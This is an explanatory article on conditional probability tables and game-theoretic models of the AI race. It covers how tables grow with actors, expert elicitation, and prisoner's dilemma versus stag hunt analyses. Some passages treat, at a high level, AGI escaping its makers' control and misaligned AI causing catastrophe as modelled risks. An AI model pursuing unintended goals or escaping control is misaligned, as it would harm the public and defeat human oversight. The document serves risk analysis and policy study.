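# Conditional Probability Tables for AI Scenarios with Several Actors

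## What does it mean for an outcome to depend on several actors' choices?

A conditional probability table lists how likely an outcome is under each combination of the conditions it depends on. In work on the future of artificial intelligence (AI), these conditions are often decisions by different actors, such as whether a government loosens its rules, whether a company tests a system before releasing it, and whether a rival state speeds up. No one actor controls the result, so a single figure for "the risk of an AI accident" combines cases where everyone holds back with cases where everyone rushes.

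### The basic terms

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) opens with a small example that illustrates most of the vocabulary. Alice wants a patio with an ocean view. A tree in her neighbour Bob's yard blocks the view, and she considers poisoning it. Bob cannot tell whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor to lower the chance that it dies over the winter.

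A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is the case. Statisticians write it with a vertical bar, so P(dies | sick) is the probability that a tree dies given that it is sick. The order matters. If 20 out of 100 trees are sick, and ten of the sick trees and four of the healthy ones die, then P(dies | sick) is 10 out of 20, or 50%, while P(sick | dies) is 10 out of 14, or about 71%.

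Whether Bob's tree dies depends on whether it is sick and whether a doctor comes. The conditional probability table for this outcome has four rows, one for each combination of those two variables, and each row gives the probabilities of death and survival. The variables that define the rows are called the outcome's parents. Alice's poison may well kill the tree, but only by making it sick, so the poison is not a parent of the tree's death. Once we know whether the tree is sick and whether a doctor came, learning about the poison doesn't change the probability that the tree dies.

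A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from parents to the variables that depend on them, never in a loop, with one conditional table for each variable. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, give the formal definition: the probability of any complete course of events is the product of one entry from each table. For Alice and Bob, leaving the patio aside, that comes to

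P(poison, sick, doctor, dies) = P(poison) × P(sick | poison) × P(doctor | sick) × P(dies | sick, doctor).

The tree's sickness and its death are chance nodes, variables to which the modeller gives probabilities. Poisoning the tree and calling the doctor are decision nodes, variables that somebody in the model sets. As Hammond and colleagues put it, a decision variable has no distribution until its agent chooses one, so two of these four factors are unspecified until then. An arrow into a chance node comes from something its probabilities depend on, whereas an arrow into a decision node comes from something the person knows when choosing. Bob sees the sickness but not the poison, so only the sickness is a parent of his decision.

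The formula can include P(doctor | sick) because, as Koller and Milch point out, a decision rule ("call the doctor if the tree looks sick") has the same form as a conditional table. It assigns probabilities to the options for each thing the person might know. Once every person has a rule, the game becomes an ordinary Bayesian network. The calculation is the same whether the rule came from a forecaster's guess about Bob, from Bob's own interests or from a modeller's stipulation, but what the resulting numbers mean depends greatly on where the rule came from.

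### Three actors and eight rows

The running example has two governments, A and B, and one AI developer, C. Each chooses to move cautiously or fast. The outcome is whether a serious AI accident happens within a fixed period, say five years. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Government A | Government B | Developer C | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cautious | cautious | cautious | 2% | 98% |
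| fast | cautious | cautious | 7% | 93% |
| cautious | fast | cautious | 7% | 93% |
| cautious | cautious | fast | 12% | 88% |
| fast | fast | cautious | 20% | 80% |
| fast | cautious | fast | 16% | 84% |
| cautious | fast | fast | 16% | 84% |
| fast | fast | fast | 35% | 65% |

The accident is a chance node with three decision nodes as parents. Each row of its conditional probability table is one choice combination, meaning one choice for every actor. With three actors and two options each, the table has eight rows, and each additional actor with two options doubles that number.

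In the row where both governments go fast and C stays cautious, the probability of an accident is 20%, written P(accident | A fast, B fast, C cautious) = 20%. The row doesn't show how likely the governments are to go fast. The two probabilities in each row must add up to 100%, but the eight in the accident column can add up to 115% because each applies to a different combination of choices.

The probability in the top row is above zero because other developers, other governments and bad luck can also cause an accident. Every row averages over the factors left out of the table, at whatever levels the modeller assumed.

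To compare two rows cleanly, change one actor's choice and hold the others still. If both governments are cautious, a switch by C from cautious to fast takes the risk from 2% to 12%, a rise of ten percentage points. If one government is fast, the same switch adds nine points (7% to 16%). If both are fast it adds fifteen (20% to 35%). So the question "how much risk does C add?" has no answer until someone specifies what A and B are doing. (To call these differences the effects of C's choice also assumes that the table is causal, which is a separate question.)

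When the effect of one actor's choice depends on what another actor chooses, the table contains an interaction. The large interaction here is between the two governments, A and B. When C is cautious, the probability rises from 2% to 7% if only A is fast, and likewise if only B is. If these effects simply added up, the probability with both fast would be 12%, but it is 20% in the table. The extra eight points come from the combination of the two choices. A real table might include them because a cautious government's regulators may still catch faulty systems that nobody would catch if both governments were racing.

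A and C together come to 16%, where simple addition gives 17%. That is technically an interaction as well, but an uninteresting one. When two causes work separately, sometimes either would have been enough to cause the accident, which still happens only once. That overlap accounts for about half a point and rounding for the rest. In the bottom row, the separate effects add up to 22%. Adding the joint effects of each pair (eight points more for A and B, one less for each government with C) brings the figure to 28%. The table has 35%, so seven points appear only when all three go fast, and nobody could have worked them out from the other seven rows.

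How the two governments' choices seem to interact also depends on the unit of measurement. If A is fast rather than cautious, the risk rises by a factor of 3.5 when B is cautious and a little under 3 when B is fast, so an analyst using ratios could report that each government's choice dampens the effect of the other's. Percentage points are more useful for estimating how many accidents to expect.

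### Three uses of the same table

In a scenario study, researchers work with single rows of the table. They fix what every actor has done, then ask what the world would look like and what would be sensible to do in it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises at RAND, an American policy research organisation, that used a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Participants had to recommend a US response to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can stand in for human thought at most or all tasks. Although the scenario was fixed, their advice differed depending on how much time they thought was available, which varied with how each of them defined AGI.

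Reading one row of the table allows a great deal of detail but doesn't show how likely that row is, and a policy that suits it may do badly in another. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, Sullivan and Feldman therefore advise policymakers, in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay on AI and geopolitics, to name a base case and then test their policies against more dangerous alternatives. With the table, this means reading several rows and looking for a choice that works acceptably in all of them.

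A forecast also needs a probability for each row. The forecaster averages the rows, using those probabilities as weights, to get one probability for the accident. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) collected the inputs for a real case in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the risk that people cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that risk would change if large language models (LLMs, the systems behind AI chatbots) gained particular abilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the best team of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

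Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but a test in April 2025 found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it. An expert in that position may have judged the row perfectly and still forecast too low a figure by giving the row too little weight. The reverse error is just as possible. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their figure for a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of a laboratory trial. Such a fall can come from lower numbers in the rows or from less weight on the dangerous rows, and the averaged figure alone is not enough to tell which.

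A game model adds a payoff for each actor to every row and is used to predict which row the actors will reach if each pursues its own interest. The prediction is usually an equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no actor gains by changing only its own choice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that C stays cautious, that a government gains 10 from being the only fast one and loses 10 from being the only cautious one, and that each government loses 100 in an accident. If B is cautious, A prefers to go fast, since a gain of 10 minus an expected accident loss of 7 is better than the expected loss of 2 from staying cautious. If B is fast, A prefers to stay cautious, since it expects to lose 17 that way and 20 if it also goes fast. The same holds for B, so in equilibrium exactly one government is fast, and the accident risk is 7%.

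Without the interaction, the row where both governments go fast holds 12% instead of 20%. If B goes fast, A's loss is now only 12 from going fast, compared with 17 from going slow. Both governments therefore go fast, and the predicted risk is 12%. This is higher than the prediction with the interaction, even though the risk in that row is lower, because the interaction deterred the second government from going fast.

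This issue arises in published models. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. In its table, a country's probability of reaching AGI first is one half if both countries choose alike, and less than one half if it stays at baseline while its rival accelerates. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost that represents catastrophic risk, and this cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. The equivalent in the running example would be for the row with both governments fast to hold 7% as well. The paper lists this among its limitations and acknowledges that a higher risk when both accelerate would change the game. I would put it near the top of the list, given how much that one row affected the result above.

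### What makes a row a clear question

All of these uses depend on two people who read the same row understanding it as the same question. "Fast" is too vague for that on its own. A workable rule might count a government as fast if, on the day the period begins, it lets developers release new systems without an outside safety test, and as cautious otherwise. Every possible policy then falls under exactly one of the two labels, so the rows are exhaustive (some row always applies) and exclusive (only one row applies).

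The date in the rule matters as much as the test. A might start fast, then turn cautious after an accident in the third year. A modeller who sorted governments by their policy at the end of the period would file this accident under "A cautious", making caution look dangerous. The length of the period also matters. If the risk continued at the same rate for ten years instead of five, the 35% in the bottom row would become about 58%.

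Outcomes need the same care, which is hard in practice even for a large recent survey that is careful by the standards of the field. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts judge 24 risks over five years under two assumed courses of action. In "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no AI-specific safeguards; in the other scenario, they adopt pragmatic mitigations. The survey defined catastrophic harm by thresholds such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual, and five of those still had more than a 10% chance with mitigations.

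In the paper's wording, "severe" financial loss ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" loss starts above $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. The risks also overlap. An AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon plausibly belongs both under dangerous capabilities and under weapons and cyberattacks, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, so adding the two probabilities would count some catastrophes twice. They also concede that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. A lasting authoritarian takeover, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The two scenarios also change the behaviour of many actors at once, so the difference between them cannot be attributed to governments or to developers separately.

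The epidemic study has a similar feature. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies also added protections against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Because both measures change at once, separating their effects would require the rows in which only the companies or only the lawmakers act. The experts gave the 0.3% baseline unconditionally, so it includes some chance that AI gains the ability and can't be used as the row in which AI lacks it.

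The list of choices can also be incomplete, and this is perhaps the easiest fault to miss because a table with a missing option can look complete. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, countries can only stay at baseline or accelerate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the same rivalry between the United States and China but includes sabotage as an option. In its one-round version, mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, although cooperation would bring both countries the highest economic growth. A model without a row for sabotage could not have produced that result, even if the numbers in its other rows were accurate.

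## How fast does the table grow?

Each option added to a table adds more rows, and every row needs its own numbers unless the modeller makes further assumptions. The running example's eight rows are manageable, but few realistic models are that small.

### Counting the numbers

Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, give a formula for how many probabilities somebody has to supply to complete a table:

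N = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ) × (s_c − 1)

Here n is the number of parents, s₁ is the number of states (possible values) of the first parent, and so on up to sₙ, and s_c is the number of states of the outcome. The first bracket gives the number of rows, which is a product because each option open to one actor can occur with each option open to the others. The second bracket gives the number of free probabilities in each row. This is one fewer than the number of outcome states because the probabilities in a row must add up to 100%, so the last one follows from the rest.

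For three actors with two options each and a yes/no outcome, the formula gives 2 × 2 × 2 × (2 − 1) = 8. The table for A, B and C contains 16 percentages, but half of them are 100% minus the percentage next to them. Some authors count every entry. *User Interface Tools for Navigation in Conditional Probability Tables* (Wang and Druzdzel, 2013) gives the size of a yes/no variable's table as 2ⁿ⁺¹ for n two-state parents, which is 16 for three parents.

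Now suppose there are five actors who can each be cautious, moderate or fast, and four outcomes: no accident, a minor one, a serious one and a catastrophe. The table has 3⁵ = 243 rows with three free probabilities in each, or 729 in total. Adding one yes/no circumstance that no actor controls, such as whether a much cheaper way of training AI turns up, doubles this to 486 rows and 1,458 probabilities.

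### More actors or more options

The number of rows depends on both the number of actors and the number of options each one has:

| Options per actor | 3 actors | 5 actors | 10 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 27 | 243 | 59,049 |
| 4 | 64 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

The table grows exponentially with the number of actors, since each new actor with three options triples the number of rows. It grows polynomially with the number of options per actor. With five actors and m options each, the table has m⁵ rows. Drury and colleagues point out that the exponent is the number of parents whose options change. If just one of five actors with three options each gains a fourth, the table grows from 243 rows to only 324.

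The number of rows grows exponentially with the number of actors and polynomially with the number of options, so adding actors eventually enlarges the table faster. At the sizes people build, though, describing every actor's behaviour on a slightly finer scale can add more rows than including another government. If a table has five actors with three options each, a sixth actor brings it to 729 rows, whereas a fourth option for every actor brings it to 1,024.

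### Choices over time

Governments and companies also change course. Suppose A, B and C each choose at the start of the five years and again halfway through, and the risk depends on the whole history. Each half has eight possible combinations of choices, so the table has 8 × 8 = 64 rows. Each actor's second choice is in effect another parent, so the accident now has six parents. If the three actors chose every year, the accident would have 15 parents and its table would have 32,768 rows.

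A modeller can shrink the table by assuming that only part of the history matters. If the risk depends only on how many of the two periods each actor spent going fast (none, one or both), 27 rows are enough. *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014) uses a similar simplification for repeated games in which players decide whether to contribute to a common good. A player who remembers the last m rounds among n players would need 2ⁿˣᵐ probabilities, one for each possible memory. The payoffs in these games depend on how often players cooperated and not on the order, so the paper considers only strategies based on these totals. This simplification is harder to defend for AI accidents, because a developer that starts fast and then turns cautious may already have released the dangerous system.

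A plan that responds to what others did grows the same way, because it is also a conditional table, like Bob's rule for calling the tree doctor. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game* (2014) represents a player's plan as a list with one probability of cooperating for each possible result of the previous round. With N players and two options each, there are 2ᴺ possible results, so if government A were one of three players, its plan would have eight entries.

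The number of plans is larger still. A complete plan for A specifies fast or cautious for its opening move and for each of the eight possible first halves. That makes nine two-way decisions, so A has 2⁹ = 512 complete plans. *Baseball, An Extensive-Form Game-Theoretic Duel* (2026), which models a pitcher against a batter, compares the number of plans with the number of sequences, meaning the moves a player makes along one path through the game. Each additional two-way decision point doubles the number of plans but adds only two sequences. A therefore has 19 sequences, two for each of the nine decision points and one for not having moved yet. *Game Theory Explorer* (2014) describes software that uses sequences to search for equilibria because their number grows more slowly.

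### Payoffs

The number of payoffs in a game model multiplies too. If n actors have m options each, the table has mⁿ cells, with n payoffs in each. *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* (2014) gives the size of the full table as proportional to n × mⁿ. The table has 24 payoffs for A, B and C, and 1,215 for five actors with three options each.

Some games avoid most of this growth. Kearns, Littman and Singh (2013), in *Graphical Models for Game Theory*, consider players whose payoffs depend only on their own choice and those of a few neighbours, such as salespeople who compete with colleagues in adjoining regions. Each player's table then grows with the number of neighbours, not the number of players. In an example from *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011), players along a road each have three options, and no player's table has more than 3⁴ = 81 entries,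 however long the road is. This kind of structure is less applicable to an AI race, because a serious accident could harm everyone, so each actor's payoff depends on everyone's choices.

### What a network of small tables saves

Bayesian networks save space in a similar way. Suppose a scenario has four yes/no events: a developer runs short of money, it shortens its safety tests, a serious flaw goes unnoticed, and an accident follows. A joint table, which gives a probability for every combination of outcomes, has 16 cells and needs 15 free numbers. If each event depends directly only on the one before it, the modeller can use a chain of small tables instead. The first event needs one number and each of the others needs two, one for each state of its parent, for a total of seven. With 20 such events, the chain needs 39 numbers and the joint table needs 1,048,575.

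The saving depends on the assumption that the developer's finances affect the accident only through the steps in between, just as Alice's poison killed the tree only by making it sick. The assumption fails if a developer short of money also monitors its released systems less closely. The modeller then has to draw an arrow directly from the developer's finances to the accident, and the accident's table grows from two numbers to four.

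*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013) describes a diagram for choosing treatments for cancer of the oesophagus, which the researchers developed with two cancer specialists. The completed part has 40 variables and needed about a thousand probabilities. A joint table for those variables would have more than a trillion cells, even if each variable had only two states.

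Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model cyberattacks by people with AI assistance as a chain of steps. An attack in their model succeeds only if every step does. They therefore ask experts how likely each step is to succeed given that the previous one did, and multiply the answers. No expert has to consider what happens after a failed step, because the attack is over. As they acknowledge, this simplification means the network can't be used to answer other questions, such as how likely one step is to succeed given success at some other step.

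A network helps much less in the running example, because it splits a joint table into one table per variable but does not split any single variable's table. If five actors with three options each all directly affect the accident, the accident's table has 243 rows, however simple the rest of the diagram is. Wang and Druzdzel report that variables with as many as ten parents are not uncommon. With ten parents, a table has thousands of entries even when each parent has only two states. The methods for shrinking such a table all rely on further assumptions about how the parents' effects combine.

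### Thin data, tired experts and strange questions

The simplest way to fill in a row is to find many past cases that match it and calculate how often the outcome occurred. Drury and colleagues discuss a medical network in which anxiety has four parents and a table of 24 rows. Its makers had 205,087 health records, or about 8,500 per row on average, and Drury and colleagues warn that the estimates could be unstable without a dataset of that kind. The cancer researchers were studying a disease that is rare in the Netherlands. Their patient records were too sparse, and the published literature contained hardly any usable figures. A researcher filling in a 243-row table about AI would want many comparable histories for each row, but there has been only one history so far.

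The remaining option is to ask experts for the probabilities, but they get tired. Das, in *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, takes the example of a small company whose efficiency depends on staff morale, staff training and managers' expertise. With five levels for each, an expert has to answer 125 questions, each of which calls for a full set of probabilities. Das argues that consecutive answers will mostly be consistent but that answers given far apart will not, because bored and tired people don't apply the same criteria throughout. Structured procedures for questioning experts can reduce bias, but, as Drury, Barons and Smith (2025) note in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, they don't reduce the number of questions.

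Some of the questions are also strange. One of Das's rows describes a company with very high morale, very little training and very poor managers. An expert who has never come across such a company must first imagine how it could exist, which in Das's view leads to more confusion than insight. The AI table has similar rows, such as one in which both governments are going fast but developer C is still cautious. One expert may suppose that C has discovered a danger and another that it has run out of computing power, so they will give probabilities for different situations.

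The time needed to fill in a table depends on how much care goes into each number. Van der Gaag and colleagues first tried standard methods, including hypothetical lotteries, and found them impractical for thousands of probabilities. They then wrote out each question in plain words beside a scale marked with percentages and phrases such as "probable", and the two specialists gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour. At that pace, 729 numbers would take four or five hours. But these were rough first estimates, to be refined later, from doctors who could recall real patients. The interviewers also spent about ten hours preparing for each two-hour session.

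Murray and colleagues asked experts for far fewer numbers, but their process took far longer. One of their nine attack models has ten factors, and each expert estimated all ten at five levels of AI capability, which made 50 estimates. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, a high and a low value, their confidence in that range and their reasons, in two rounds. Murray and colleagues say the process takes weeks or months, and they used language models for the thousands of estimates across all their scenarios. Experts filling in a table about AI accidents need a process closer to this one than to the doctors' quick first pass, because they have no past cases to draw on.

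### Where direct questioning breaks down

Celeux, Corset and colleagues (2009) write in *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* that it is "impossible" to evaluate all the conditional probabilities when a variable has more than three or four parents. Most of their variables have two states, so a table at that limit usually has only eight to 16 rows. They also say that most experts, when asked how likely throat cancer is in a non-smoker, tend to give the figure for people in general.

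This limit comes from experience with experts on nuclear plant maintenance, not from an experiment. It also looks too strict as a general rule, at least for the number of questions, because the cancer specialists completed a table that required 80 assessments.

The psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues measured a limit, though for a different task, in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). According to the University of Queensland (2005), they gave 30 academics bar graphs of interactions between variables and asked them to finish incomplete descriptions to match the graphs. Accuracy and speed dropped significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and a typical comment at the four-way level was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." The participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions.

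The experiment, in which people read graphs of interactions, is more relevant to checking a finished table than to filling one in. An expert who fills in a row pictures a single situation and doesn't need to grasp the pattern across all the rows. With three actors, a reader can still find the three-way interaction in the table and judge whether it is plausible. But an expert who fills in all 243 rows for five actors might be unable to tell whether a five-way interaction in the answers reflects a real belief or noise. Scenario methods that ask about only two choices at a time avoid this problem, but their questions cannot capture a five-way interaction.

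## What do game models of the AI race put in their tables?

Economists and strategists who model the AI race as a game fill in their tables by assuming a simple rule for how likely each outcome is under each combination of choices, instead of asking experts for hundreds of numbers. Some disagreements in this literature, including whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, depend on how much danger the rule adds when a second actor joins the race.

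### Two countries and four numbers

In the two-country model by Abraham and colleagues, exactly one country will develop AGI. Each country chooses a baseline or accelerated programme once, without knowing the other's choice. An accelerated programme moves faster but does less to reduce risks. The first conditional table gives the probability that a country is the "first mover", written Pr(FM = 1 | a₁, a₂) for country 1, where a₁ and a₂ are the two countries' choices.

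| Country 1 | Country 2 | Probability that country 1 is first |
|---|---|---|
| baseline | baseline | 0.5 |
| accelerated | baseline | 1 − x |
| baseline | accelerated | x |
| accelerated | accelerated | 0.5 |

Here x is a number between 0 and 0.5. Because the countries are alike in every other way, this one number fills all four rows.

The country that gets AGI first receives A. The other country receives B, which is also positive because that country can adopt the technology later. If either country accelerates, both bear a loss, c. This number combines how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be, so c = 10 could stand for a 1% chance of losing 1,000 or a 10% chance of losing 100.

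A country's expected payoff averages A and B, using its chances of coming first and second as weights, and subtracts c where it applies. For country 1 this gives:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country 1: accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

To find country 1's best reply, the choice that pays it most given what country 2 does, compare the two entries in a column. If country 2 stays at baseline, accelerating raises country 1's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is an increase of 0.5 − x. Coming first instead of second is worth A − B. Accelerating therefore pays if

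(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If country 2 accelerates, accelerating too raises country 1's chance from x to 0.5, the same increase as before. But both entries in this column contain −c, so c cancels. Country 1 can't avoid the risk by holding back, and accelerating is its best reply however large c is.

Suppose x = 0.3, A = 100 and B = 40 (invented numbers). The threshold is 0.2 × 60 = 12, and country 1's payoffs are as follows:

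| Country 1 | Country 2 | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | baseline | 70 | 70 |
| accelerated | baseline | 72 | 67 |
| baseline | accelerated | 48 | 43 |
| accelerated | accelerated | 60 | 55 |

With c = 10, accelerating gives a country a higher payoff whether the other stays at baseline (72 against 70) or accelerates (60 against 48). Both therefore accelerate and get 60, although both would have got 70 at baseline, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 15, each country prefers to match the other, so staying at baseline together and accelerating together are both equilibria. The difficulty in this coordination game is being sure that the other country will also hold back.

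### The cost of a second racer

The cancellation happens because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Suppose instead that the first country to accelerate causes one loss and the second causes another. Country 1 then weighs its gain of 12 against the first loss if country 2 is at baseline, and against the second loss if country 2 is accelerating.

| Cost from the first racer | Added cost from the second | Best reply | Equilibrium |
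|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | accelerate in either case | both accelerate |
| 15 | 0 | match the other country | both accelerate or neither does |
| 10 | 15 | do the opposite | exactly one accelerates |
| 15 | 15 | stay at baseline in either case | neither accelerates |

The first two rows are the games Abraham and colleagues describe. The third is chicken, which has the same form as the running example, where the second government held back because going fast would have raised the risk too much. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI because, with a single fixed c, it would require something odd, such as a cautious country being more likely to come first. With a separate cost for the second racer, chicken appears at ordinary values.

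Which version is more plausible depends on the type of catastrophe. If the danger is that the first AGI escapes control, a second programme that never finishes may add little risk. But Abraham and colleagues also intend c to cover conflict between great powers and misuse, such as help with building weapons. Two hurried programmes seem likely to create more of both than one would.

The model has a second version in which the race lasts for many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect a return from ordinary progress in AI. Call this return C for each country if both stay at baseline, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If the countries have to stick to one policy throughout, both staying at baseline is an equilibrium when

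((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

With c = 10, the second bracket is 2. If p = 0.9, C needs to exceed F by only about 0.22 to turn the earlier dilemma into a game where restraint can last. If p = 0.5, C needs to exceed F by 2. If the countries can also react to each other, the threat of permanent acceleration can deter a country from accelerating if it cares enough about later rounds.

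The probability p is the same in all four rows, so accelerating affects which country gets AGI first but not how soon AGI arrives. If accelerating also made AGI arrive sooner, an accelerating country would lose some rounds of interim returns, and restraint might be easier to sustain.

Root also adds repetition, but in that model it makes the competition worse. Root starts with a one-round game of mutual sabotage and adds, in order, "wonder weapons" that arrive with AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the situation less stable. Only the last extension, in which risks from misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and proliferation accumulate, creates possible conditions for cooperation. The results probably differ from those of Abraham and colleagues because a quiet round yields a return in their model, whereas in Root's a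 rival may use the time to gain a decisive weapon or attack first.

### Pausing instead of going slower

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, one country develops AGI even if both stay at baseline. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, instead considers a choice between building superintelligence and pausing, where nothing happens if both sides pause. The post is a reply to two arguments. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any arms-control agreement would be very unstable because breaking out of it is too easy. More recently, Hunter Ash pointed out that a country can answer a nuclear attack but can't retaliate once a rival's superintelligence is running, and concluded that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

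Let W be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control. The loser loses the same amount. Let q be the probability that the winner loses control of its AI, and D the size of the loss that both sides then suffer. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the gains and losses from the contest average out to zero. One side's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
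|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| Build | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

If the rival builds, building is again the best reply, because qD appears in both entries and cancels just as c did. If the rival pauses, building pays only when (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which means that q is below

W / (W + D).

Below this threshold the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it the race is a stag hunt, a coordination game in which both sides would prefer that both pause. If doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, close to Ash's figure. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. The post calls a factor of nine conservative, and notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more.

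The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, because a side considering building alone is comparing victory with a mutual pause. The author therefore argues that Ash's worry about losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That is right about the type of game, but the worry still matters to a side that is unsure whether its rival will pause. If W = 10, D = 90, q = 20% and losing costs 10, pausing is the better bet when the rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If losing costs 30, the rival has to be at least 62% likely to pause. The author does say that verification and assurance are the hard part, and a greater fear of losing makes them harder.

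One commenter questioned the payoffs, suggesting that victory might be at least as good as doom is bad for somebody who expects to use it to shape the whole future. Individual leaders might also see superintelligence as their chance to escape ageing and death. Either view raises the threshold. The author replied that most government decision-makers aren't thinking about life extension, though heads of AI companies might be. The commenter also suggested that losing may not be so bad if the winner shares many of the loser's values. The author answered that this doesn't change the threshold, but that at very low values of q both sides could then prefer racing to a mutual pause.

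The most important reply concerns the assumption that only the winner's system can cause doom, which is why q is the same whether one side builds or both do. Replying to another comment, the author acknowledged that if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause doom, pausing could become the only equilibrium across the upper range of q.

Suppose, keeping the payoffs above, that each system built has its own separate 20% chance of causing doom. If both sides build, the probability of doom is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. Against a rival that builds, building has an expected payoff of −32.4 and pausing −26, so pausing is better whatever the rival does. Under this assumption, the game is a stag hunt only when q is between 10% and about 11%. Above that range, neither side would build even if it expected the other to. Separate risks therefore strengthen the post's conclusion that a pause can hold, but they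 make its description of the game as a stag hunt mostly wrong.

### Where the winner-only assumption comes from

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman made the same assumption in *Racing to the Precipice*, which much of this literature builds on. In their model, several teams race to build the first AI and can skimp on safety to get there sooner. According to the abstract reproduced in *A model of AI development*, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill.

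*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the structure. Each team has a capability, which determines how fast it would go without precautions, and a level of safety, which slows it down. The winner's level of safety determines the likelihood of disaster. Enmity is how much a team minds a rival winning, compared with a disaster.

The disaster probability in this model is a result, not an assumption. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. Safety runs from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk). A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e is the enmity. The stronger team is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s.

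1. To overtake, the weaker team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and avoids disaster with a probability of about s − Δ.
2. If it lets the stronger team win, it gets 1 − e with probability s.
3. It therefore overtakes if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e.

The stronger team can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e and still win, and the disaster risk is 1 − Δ/e, or zero if the lead Δ is at least as large as the enmity e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the risk is 80%. If the lead and enmity are both 0.5, the stronger team can be completely safe and still win.

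The risk depends on the lead in this way only because both teams know how large it is. A policy of openness about capabilities could therefore make an uneven race safer, because teams that discover they are far apart have less reason to compete. It could also make a close race more dangerous, because teams that discover they are close have more reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager have studied uncertainty about capabilities in international technology races.

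### Formulas instead of rows

Safety is a continuous quantity in that model, so no table can list every choice. Even if three firms could spend only whole percentages of their budgets on safety, the table would need 101³ rows, or just over a million. The modeller instead writes a formula that takes everyone's choices and returns the probability that would go in the corresponding row.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed raise a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while those put into safety lower the risk of doom but delay AGI. Each firm chooses its split in response to the others', and the probability of doom follows from these choices. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and both the total speed and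 the risk of doom rise.

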